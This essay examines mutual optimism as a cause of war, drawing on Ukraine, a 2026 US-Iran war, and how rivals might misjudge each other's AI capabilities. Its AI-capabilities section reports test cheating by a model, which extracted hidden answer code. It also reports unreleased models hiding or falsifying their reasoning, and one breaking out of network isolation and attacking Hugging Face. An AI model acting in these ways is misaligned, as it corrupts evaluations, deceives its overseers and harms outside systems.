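A simplified example shows how both hopes can be reasonable. Suppose Norland is much stronger than Sudland. There is an even chance that Sudland's army is brittle and will collapse at once, and an even chance that Norland is impatient and will give up if it doesn't win at once. If the army holds and Norland persists, either side is equally likely to win the long war that follows. Norland knows that it is patient, and Sudland knows that its army is sound, but neither knows this about the other. Norland sees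 a 50 per cent chance of winning quickly and a 25 per cent chance of winning a long war, or 75 per cent in total. Sudland sees a 50 per cent chance that Norland will give up and a 25 per cent chance of winning a long war, which also makes 75 per cent. Their estimates add up to 150 per cent, although both sides began with the same beliefs and reasoned correctly.

In the full model, the strong state first makes a harsh offer that only a weak opponent with little resolve would accept. If the opponent refuses and survives, a strong state with little resolve offers better terms. The harsh offer is attractive because the strong state might crush the opponent and then not need to make concessions later.

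The account fits the first days of the war in Ukraine quite well, but it fits events after the Russian failure at Kyiv less well. By April 2022 it was clear that Ukraine would not collapse, yet neither side gave up. Lee Jong-eun argues that wars continue after hopes of a quick victory have gone because governments want some gain to show for their casualties and each side fears that an undefeated enemy will exploit a peace. He writes that Russia has suffered more than a million casualties and still insists on the whole of the Donbas. *Merkury Smashed, Record High Russian Casualties and that Kushner Interview* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted just under 63,000 Russian casualties for November 2026 with two days of the month left. This would be the highest monthly figure of the war, though it is an enemy's estimate.

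False optimism explains how and when Russia invaded Ukraine better than it explains the underlying dispute. If Putin's estimates had been accurate, he would hardly have sent his army to Kyiv with a ten-day plan. He might have attacked on a smaller front with a larger force, or waited. But he also feared that Ukraine was moving permanently towards the West, and Moscow's draft treaties of December 2021 demanded much more than Ukrainian neutrality, including the removal of NATO forces from eastern Europe.

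### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him (Bucy, *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, 2026). According to *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Seven American service members died. Iran also stopped nearly all tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

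A ceasefire on 8 April ended this first phase but not the war. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but it soon collapsed over the strait, and American strikes resumed in July. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait, and Iran was demanding that they take a route it controlled. Qatar and Pakistan were trying to restart talks. Trump had given Tehran until early 2027 to reach an agreement.

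The American and Israeli governments said they had to act to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. Other American aims have shifted. A *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Minval Politika's *США наступили на старые грабли* lists regime change, an end to the nuclear programme and the reopening of the strait, which Iran closed only after the war began. In November Trump said he had not cared much about regime change, according to Al Bayan's *ترامب نحو إبرام اتفاق دائم مع إيران*, but a remark made nine months later cannot establish what he wanted in February.

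Iran did not choose when this war began, and its stated aims are conditions for ending it. Officials have mentioned an end to the fighting on all fronts, the release of frozen funds and the lifting of the blockade. These are among seven conditions that, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026), Iran has never published in full. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi also insists on keeping enriched uranium in the country, though Iran denies wanting a bomb.

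### What Washington expected

Three weeks into the war, Monica Duffy Toft, a scholar of international security, called overconfidence the "Achilles' heel" of leaders who think they have an easy victory (Toft 2026). In the version FlaglerLive republished, she argues that American leaders drew the wrong lesson from their rapid success in Venezuela in January. Her most useful evidence is that, before the war, Energy Secretary Chris Wright dismissed fears of disruption to the oil market because prices had barely moved during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. After a closed briefing, Senator Chris Murphy, an opposition Democrat, said the administration had no plan for the strait.

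James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?* that the US administration never fully vetted its war with Iran, never decided what it wanted, and never asked how Iran might offset American superiority. He may be right, but only the records of the discussions could establish what officials asked, and these remain secret.

Trump later gave a different account, saying on 20 November that he had initially expected crude oil to reach $300 a barrel, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). If so, he expected a worse economic shock than his energy secretary did, and did not go to war because of false optimism about oil. But he said this after his party had lost the Senate, while defending a war that his vice president blamed for the defeat. Wright's remark is better evidence because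 he made it before he knew how the war would go, though a minister's public remark does not show what the president believed.

There were warnings about a war with Iran. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* describes a $250 million war game that the American armed forces held in 2002 against an Iran-like power in the Persian Gulf. The officer playing the enemy used missiles and small boats to sink much of the American fleet, and the organisers then refloated it and restricted what he could do. Early in 2026, Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Why Trump Hesitates to Go to War with Iran* predicted that a war would be long, costly and unpredictable, because Iran planned to exhaust its enemies' missile defences rather than defeat them quickly. The article was right about the war, but its explanation of why Trump was holding back soon went out of date. The Americans had made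 the opposite mistake over Ukraine, where they foresaw the invasion but misjudged how the war would go.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* likewise concludes that analysts had predicted much of what happened and that little of their work shaped the decision. This is a serious criticism of how the decision was made, but showing that the evidence clearly pointed one way would also require collecting the forecasts that turned out wrong.

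Even less is known about the other two governments. Israel has not opened the records of its deliberations, and no comparable documents show what Iran's leaders expected to happen if they refused American terms. Toft says Iran had rebuilt and dispersed its forces since June 2025, so its commanders evidently prepared to survive an attack. An observer cannot tell from these preparations alone whether they were confident or desperate.

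### Prevention or optimism

The official defence of the war is preventive. In November Trump said that he would do it again, "because we cannot allow Iran to have a nuclear weapon." A government that accepts this reasoning may attack even if it correctly estimates the war's losses and expense.

Iran's recovery after June 2025 fits both explanations. An American planner who knew about it had more reason to strike soon, before Iran grew stronger, and less reason to expect an easy campaign. According to Toft, American planners did not know how far the recovery had gone.

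Yet a preventive war makes sense only if force will prevent the threat. *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes a European official who had received an intelligence briefing as saying that the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended" and worsened the nuclear problem. Another official says that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably buried deep inside a mountain, and that Iran now has every incentive to pursue a secret programme. If they are right, the case for preventive war was itself optimistic about what bombing could achieve. Outsiders cannot check these claims, because both officials spoke anonymously and Iran will not admit inspectors while the war continues.

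The war's outcome is also still open, so any verdict on pre-war expectations is provisional. In April the analyst Jim Lamson told Young (2026), in *A Military Balance Sheet in the U.S. and Israeli War With Iran*, that he saw no clear winner. In July Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded that Washington's central objectives had not materialised. Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, argues that the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing the war. By contrast, an American official says that economic pressure is devastating Iran so badly that Trump has no need for major combat. Critics can already show that Washington underestimated the war's length and cost, though it was right about which side had the better air force.

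After nearly nine months of war, both governments were acting as if time favoured them. Trump was counting on the blockade to force concessions, while Iranian leaders were encouraged by his party's losses in the midterm elections. This situation fits Debs's model fairly well, in which the weaker state survives the initial attack and then hopes that the stronger one will tire of the war.

His model may also explain why Iran wants concessions in advance. If a strong state cannot bind itself to future terms, the weaker one can ask for more at the start instead of fighting, because it expects the strong state to raise its demands later. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that negotiations could follow only after America applied Iran's conditions. So even if both governments agreed about how long Iran could hold out, distrust might still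 prevent a settlement.

### The missing peaceful crises

Anyone who looks for optimism in these cases will find it, partly because only crises that ended in war were chosen. Sharon's monograph applies Blainey's seven factors to the Gulf War alone, so it cannot show whether the same factors would also have appeared in a crisis that ended peacefully.

A historian who studies only wars cannot tell whether false optimism makes war more likely. Suppose that ten of 100 crises led to war, and that at least one government was falsely optimistic in eight of those ten. If at least one government was also falsely optimistic in 72 of the 90 peaceful crises, war followed in 10 per cent of the crises with false optimism and 10 per cent of those without it, so optimism made no difference. If only 27 of the peaceful crises involved false optimism, war followed in 23 per cent of the crises with it and 3 per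 cent of those without it.

Lists of disappointed war leaders can also mislead, because it is easy to leave out the leaders who were right. Lindsay recalls Thomas Jefferson's prediction in 1812 that taking Canada would be "a mere matter of marching", and calls the war with Spain in 1898 the one major war that the United States won quickly and decisively. He does not mention the Gulf War of 1991. The American leaders who expected a quick result in Venezuela in January 2026 were right about the operation itself, whatever it later led them to expect of Iran.

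Knowing the outcome also changes which evidence seems important. If Iran's government had collapsed in March 2026, Wright's remark about oil prices would now look like sound judgement, and the 2002 war game would seem unimportant. Researchers can best guard against this by using forecasts made before a war, as long as they collect those that proved wrong as well as those that proved right.

Crises that end peacefully are harder to document than wars. Johnson compared two of them with two wars. Bas and Schub's statistics include pairs of states that stayed out of conflict, but Bas and Schub had to calculate what those governments expected instead of reading it in government records. A more direct method is to compare decisions by the same leader. In October 1994 Saddam again moved elite divisions towards Kuwait, but he withdrew them within days when the United States sent forces. He may have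 learned from 1991 what the Americans would do, or he may have intended only a threat.

Stalin's refusals in 1949 are better evidence, because the records include his reasons. Most governments that consider an attack and decide against it leave few records of the decision, and few researchers look for them. Historians searched for Stalin's refusals because they wanted to explain the war he approved a year later.

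## What rivals can know about each other's AI strength

A government judging a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) can see quantity more easily than quality, as could an inspector counting Japanese regiments in 1904, but the government has fewer things to count. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

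To judge how much AI improves a rival's chances in a war, a government would have to estimate the rival's computing power, the quality of its models, how far its armed forces have adopted them, and how much difference they would make in battle. A state has a secret AI lead if it knows it has an advantage in any of these and its rival either does not know of the advantage or cannot measure it.

| What a rival has to estimate | What outsiders can see | What they mostly cannot see |
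|---|---|---|
| Computing power | large buildings, cooling equipment, chip sales | smaller sites, the exact chips, what the chips are working on |
| Quality of models | released models, test scores, published results | unreleased models and training methods |
| Military adoption | budgets, contracts, officials' statements | classified systems and how well units use them |
| Effect in battle | performance in earlier wars | performance against a new enemy |

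### Computing power

The most capable models need data centres so large that outsiders can find them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looks for them in satellite images, building permits, news reports and company announcements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

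If the researchers know the number and type of chips at a site, they estimate its power by multiplying the number of chips by the power that each chip's server draws. Otherwise they often have to rely on the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable evidence. About 80 per cent of the time, an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The estimate for Colossus 2 is well inside this range, so even the ranking of the top two sites is uncertain.

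Electrical power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives Colossus 2 the largest computing capacity of any site, although New Carlisle has more power. It puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Horinger has about 18 per cent as much power, so an analyst who compared the two sites by power alone would overestimate Horinger's relative capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

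Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) explains how researchers judged when each building at the site began operating. They looked for colour blurs on the cooling fans, which suggest that the fans are turning, for water vapour above the towers, and for cars parked outside. They estimate that the site had the computing power of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early March 2026 and 81,000 by mid-August. A government still relying on the March pictures in August would have missed about three-quarters of the site's capacity.

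Intelligence services and other outsiders can sometimes estimate the most computing power a rival could be hiding, even if they can't find it. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI used the supply of this memory to estimate how much computing power Huawei's chips will provide. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

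The ceiling applies only to Huawei's own chips, though, and China can also use foreign ones. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The American government would at least know how many such sales it had licensed.

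In September 2026 Epoch's data covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. Smaller data centres are harder to find, and together they may matter a good deal. A picture of a data centre's roof also doesn't show what the chips below are doing, because a data centre can run many jobs at once. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large for a state to keep secret, and that it would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They are probably right that a state could not hide the buildings, but their second claim looks weaker, since a company can train its next model and serve its customers from the same site.

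### Test scores that disagree

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but the results depend heavily on the rules of the test. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

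METR could treat the cheating in three ways:

- If it counted those attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours.
- If it left them out, the time horizon was 71 hours, with a margin of error stretching from 13 hours to 11,400.
- If it counted them as successes, the time horizon was over 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Which figure is used affects which company seems to be ahead. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

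Two governments could reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is even if they have the same test results, because they might treat cheating differently. A model that finds an unintended way into a computer system has failed a fair test of software engineering, but it has shown a skill that is useful in a cyberattack, so a general might not count the cheating as failure.

METR also knew much more than a foreign intelligence service would. OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning and answered its questions. METR still had to rely on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve the post. METR says they did not change its conclusions, but a suspicious rival could not check that.

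In September, ARC Prize published very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", the scores were 35.2 and 96.7 per cent.

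Both scores are valid. The score from the standard harness lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms, while the other score shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A government assessing a threat would want to know what a rival's model can do with those features, but it may not have them or know which settings work best. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long histories raised its score. If a developer can underrate its own model this way, a rival easily can too.

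Careless comparison can produce the opposite error and exaggerate one model's lead over another. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra's score on that harness was about eight times the older model's, rather than the thirteen times implied by the published comparison.

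Analysts who compare whole countries disagree as well. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that China matches the G7 and its partners in AI models but is well behind in chips and cloud computing. CFR's article describes a gap between Chinese laboratories and the leading American models. The two assessments may use different dates or tests, but a Chinese or American official could find a respectable source for either view.

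### A measure from inside a company

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the kind of figures that companies usually keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. He admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

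The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists some perplexity scores on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

A rival could learn something from OpenAI's perplexity figures, but not how its own models compare, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code and other companies train on different data. The measure also leaves out what a model gains from later training and from reasoning at length. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years of rapid progress separate the two models. A government watching only this number would have missed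 nearly all of that progress. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, no such measurements are available from other laboratories.

### Models that developers hold back

Rivals cannot learn what a company has not released by testing its released models. In 2026, selected users received several models before the public did, or in a stronger form. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, repeats a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". An executive order had asked some companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review, so American officials could see a model before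 foreign officials could test it.

Some of these delays were short. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when the company launched the model in September, it began with a limited set of organisations and planned to open access to paying users within days. Other restrictions are meant to last. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it. A foreign tester whose request Fable refused would learn little about what Mythos can do.

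The larger gap is between released models and those that companies use only internally. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, some of whom wanted to keep future models in-house permanently. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 a week earlier, and thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

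Anonymous employees may exaggerate what their companies' models can do, but some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. A rival can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so a proof is much better evidence of a model's ability than a boast. But it does not show how well the same model would plan an air campaign.

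A company may also be unable to use all the strength it has. Mills's sources said that the newest models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them broke through the barriers isolating it from outside networks. If developers cannot trust a model's output, they may misjudge their own lead, and an outsider who knows only that the model exists could overestimate or underestimate that lead.

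### From a company's lead to a military one

The best American model belongs to a company, and the armed forces gain from it only if they can buy it, trust it and train people to use it. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might benefit from AI by spreading it through its economy, even if it doesn't lead in developing it. Similarly, an army that made thorough use of last year's models might gain more than one that had barely begun to use this year's. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they can be used.

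A company and its government may disagree about how the company's AI model should be used. In February 2026 the US Defense Department fell out publicly with Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A Chinese analyst who counted Anthropic's best model as part of American military strength would have been wrong, at least for a time.

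Contracts give outsiders some idea of what armed forces are adopting. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Chinese military units also publish some of their purchase notices. These documents show that a military bought a system, but seldom whether, or how much, soldiers use it. Officials occasionally say more. In 2024 an American official disclosed that software for recognising objects in images had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, but she did not say how much it had improved the strikes.

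AI's effect in battle is the hardest to estimate because it also depends on the enemy. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. They also suggest that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers. It would then be wrong about its own forces, which it ordinarily knows best.

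Public evidence of secret military advantages in AI is thin and indirect. It shows that companies hold stronger models than they sell, that the American government can see some of them early, and that armed forces are buying AI. The most concrete evidence of what an unreleased model can do to an outside target comes from an accident, the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mills lists it among the incidents that unreleased models caused. The attack revealed a company's cyber capability, but it does not show that any armed force has a similar weapon ready. Governments would try to hide such a weapon, however, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that none exists.

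### How long a secret can last

Theft is one of several things that make secrecy difficult. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's secrets about AI chips and the software that links them in large clusters, and a jury later convicted him. He had begun copying files in 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. After a successful theft, the victim may also wrongly believe it is still ahead.

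Information also leaks from companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, spoke in detail about his company's computing resources and Huawei's hardware. Analysts then had to work out which technical claims were plausible. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt. Unnamed sources disclosed the plan more than a year before the site could open, but did not reveal the size of the chip order or the type of chip.

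People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, who had spent many years at Google, moved to the Chinese company ByteDance to lead its research on AI models. A researcher in his position can know which approaches worked and which failed without taking any documents.

A country can learn something about how many AI chips a rival has if both use the same suppliers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. As long as they do, sellers and export officials in rival countries will know a good deal about what Chinese developers have bought, though less about what they have smuggled.

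Rivals can learn a method without spying, by reading published research or rediscovering the method themselves. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and concealed most details of how it worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model of similar ability, with a paper explaining its training method. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

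A rival who waits four months can therefore study an open model close to what the leaders were selling. But those four months are counted from a model's release. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after release arrives ten months after the company first had it. If developers stopped releasing their best models, as some of Mills's sources suggest, the lag would grow and outsiders would find it harder to measure.

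Most of these limits apply more to commercial secrets than to military ones. An armed force does not publish papers to attract recruits or sell access to its best system, and it can prosecute former staff who talk. It may start from a widely known model, then train it on classified data and connect it to its own sensors and weapons. A rival with an equally good model would still not know how well the combined system worked.

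## Whether secret AI leads would make leaders overconfident

Secret AI leads could produce the mutual optimism that Blainey thought so dangerous, but only if each leader thinks his country has a hidden advantage that would decide a war, and does not suspect that the rival is hiding something similar.

Rendall and colleagues think such a war is possible. They consider current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong, and warn that two countries might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. They expect the danger to be greatest in a crisis, when leaders would have to absorb huge amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure.

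The bargaining example shows how much a government's beliefs about its own secret lead and its rival's matter. Norland and Sudland are again evenly matched on the public evidence, and the total cost of fighting is 0.20. Each government assigns probability q to having a secret AI lead that works, and probability r to its rival having one. A lead adds d to its holder's chances of winning, and equal leads cancel out. Each government therefore puts its own chances at 0.5 + d(q − r). The two estimates add up to 1 + 2d(q − r), and no settlement is possible if 2d(q − r) is more than 0.20.

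| What both governments believe | q | d | r | Each side's estimate | Excess | Settlement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have a decisive lead and they don't | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.35 | no |
| Our lead may not be real | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.15 | yes |
| A lead would not matter much | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.14 | yes |
| They may well have one too | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.15 | yes |

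With these numbers, doubt about any one of the three beliefs is enough to make a settlement possible, and so is an accurate estimate by one side. For example, if Norland thinks as in the first row but Sudland puts its own chances at 0.50, the excess is 0.175. The worry about secret leads therefore depends on how likely real governments are to hold all three beliefs together.

### Trusting an untested advantage

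Armed forces may trust a new technology more than they should. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz divides the life of a military technology into three periods. At first, people expect more from it than it can do. Later it improves, but early failures have made them trust it too little. Finally, with experience, their expectations match its performance. Horowitz thinks the first period is the most dangerous, partly because armed forces might believe that AI gives them an advantage in surveillance and take more chances in a crisis. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it.

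This supports the worry less than it appears to. An officer who overrates AI in general should overrate the enemy's AI too, which would make him more afraid of the enemy. To become too optimistic about a war, he has to overrate his own side's systems more than the enemy's. The two armies may also be in different periods. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. A general like that would discount his country's secret lead even if it was real.

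James Fearon gives another reason for doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND Corporation and University of Pennsylvania collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If AI makes it easier to break into military computers, commanders on both sides will be less sure that their own systems will work. When something fails, they may not know whether the enemy caused it. Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely, because starting any complex operation would be riskier. War would become more likely if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other side's systems.

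Leaders' public statements don't settle whether they believe in such leads. According to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump insists that the United States is ahead of China in AI and will stay ahead. But a politician may say this to please voters or investors, and a leader can believe that their country leads in AI without believing that it would win a war.

### Whether a lead could decide a war

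Fearon's main argument is that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He applies this to everything from today's systems to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To invade a nuclear-armed rival safely, a state would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons first, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

Destroying a rival's nuclear forces would mean finding and hitting all its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could make the attack harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker, because a desperate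 state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

If Fearon is right, leaders can be very optimistic about a battle and still have good reason to settle. In the first row of the table, the excess of 0.35 is 0.15 more than the total cost of fighting. Suppose each side would count a nuclear exchange as a loss of twenty times the coast's value. A chance of about four in a thousand that the war would lead to one would then add 0.15 to the total expected cost, enough to make a settlement possible again.

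However, nuclear weapons do not remove false optimism altogether. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A leader who is too optimistic about how soon his rival will back down may take a risk he would have refused if he had judged the rival's resolve correctly. This can happen even if he never expected to disarm the rival.

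AI could also matter more in a fight over territory that neither side thinks worth a nuclear war. Fearon's example is Taiwan, where better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. On the whole, he expects AI to help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground while defenders watch and shoot. He also expects new designs to take time to become usable weapons, and a rival may use that time to prepare.

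The arguments so far concern what AI can do, but leaders act on what they think it can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, makes this distinction and argues that stability depends on leaders' beliefs. Fearon accepts that a leader might believe that a first strike could disarm the enemy, but doubts that many would try one without being able to test it. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that such fears, even if groundless, could make governments quick to shoot. But those governments would act out of fear of losing their weapons rather than confidence that they would win.

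### Whether each side would suspect the other

The belief that only one's own side has a secret is the hardest of the three to defend. People who follow the industry know that AI companies keep stronger models than they release. A president who learns of his own country's hidden lead has an obvious reason to ask what the other country is hiding. If the rival then refuses to back down, Fey and Ramsay's argument gives him a second reason to ask. Leaders do miss such inferences, but the Russians missed them in 1904 partly because they held the Japanese army in contempt, whereas American and Chinese officials mostly describe each other as serious competitors in AI.

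Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI). She uses the term for a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many subjects. Until AGI arrives, governments will be unsure of one another's capabilities, intentions and limits. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

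She warns about miscalculation, but only part of her argument concerns optimism. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that governments assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival's weapons are for attack or defence. A government that assumes the worst about its rival's AI will be pessimistic about its own chances. In the table's terms, if each side is as sure of the other's secret lead as of its own, both put their chances at 0.50 and the excess disappears. Ambiguity can then still cause an arms race, or a hasty attack by a government that expects to fall behind. It causes mutual optimism only if both governments make hopeful guesses about what they do not know.

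Espionage can erase a country's secret lead while its leaders still believe they have one. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state spies from stealing their technology. Other countries would then stay close behind, limited mainly by their computing power. Suppose Norland has a lead worth 25 points and Sudland secretly steals it. Sudland knows its chances are back to 0.5, but Norland still puts its own at 0.75. The two estimates add up to 1.25, so the countries cannot settle. If Norland thought there was an even chance that Sudland had stolen the lead, it would put its own chances at 0.625, and a settlement would be possible. War may therefore be less likely when espionage is frequently reported than when a theft goes unnoticed.

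Kreps proposes to shorten the ambiguous period by developing AGI faster and more openly. Brundage objects that fast competition leads companies and governments to neglect safety, and that this is already happening. Kreps's proposal also assumes enough openness for the main governments to follow one another's test results and training scale. Without that openness, faster progress makes the problem worse, because intelligence estimates go out of date sooner. Kreps recognises that openness is hard to get, since a government that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

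### Fear of being overtaken

Some writers think AI is more likely to cause war through fear than through confidence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. The saboteurs might begin with cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The writers call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from seeking such dominance.

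A government could carry out such sabotage even if it judged the current military balance accurately. Its reason would be the same commitment problem that drives other preventive wars.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the forecast. Political leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other to stop research that looks harmless. Some critics they cite go further, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

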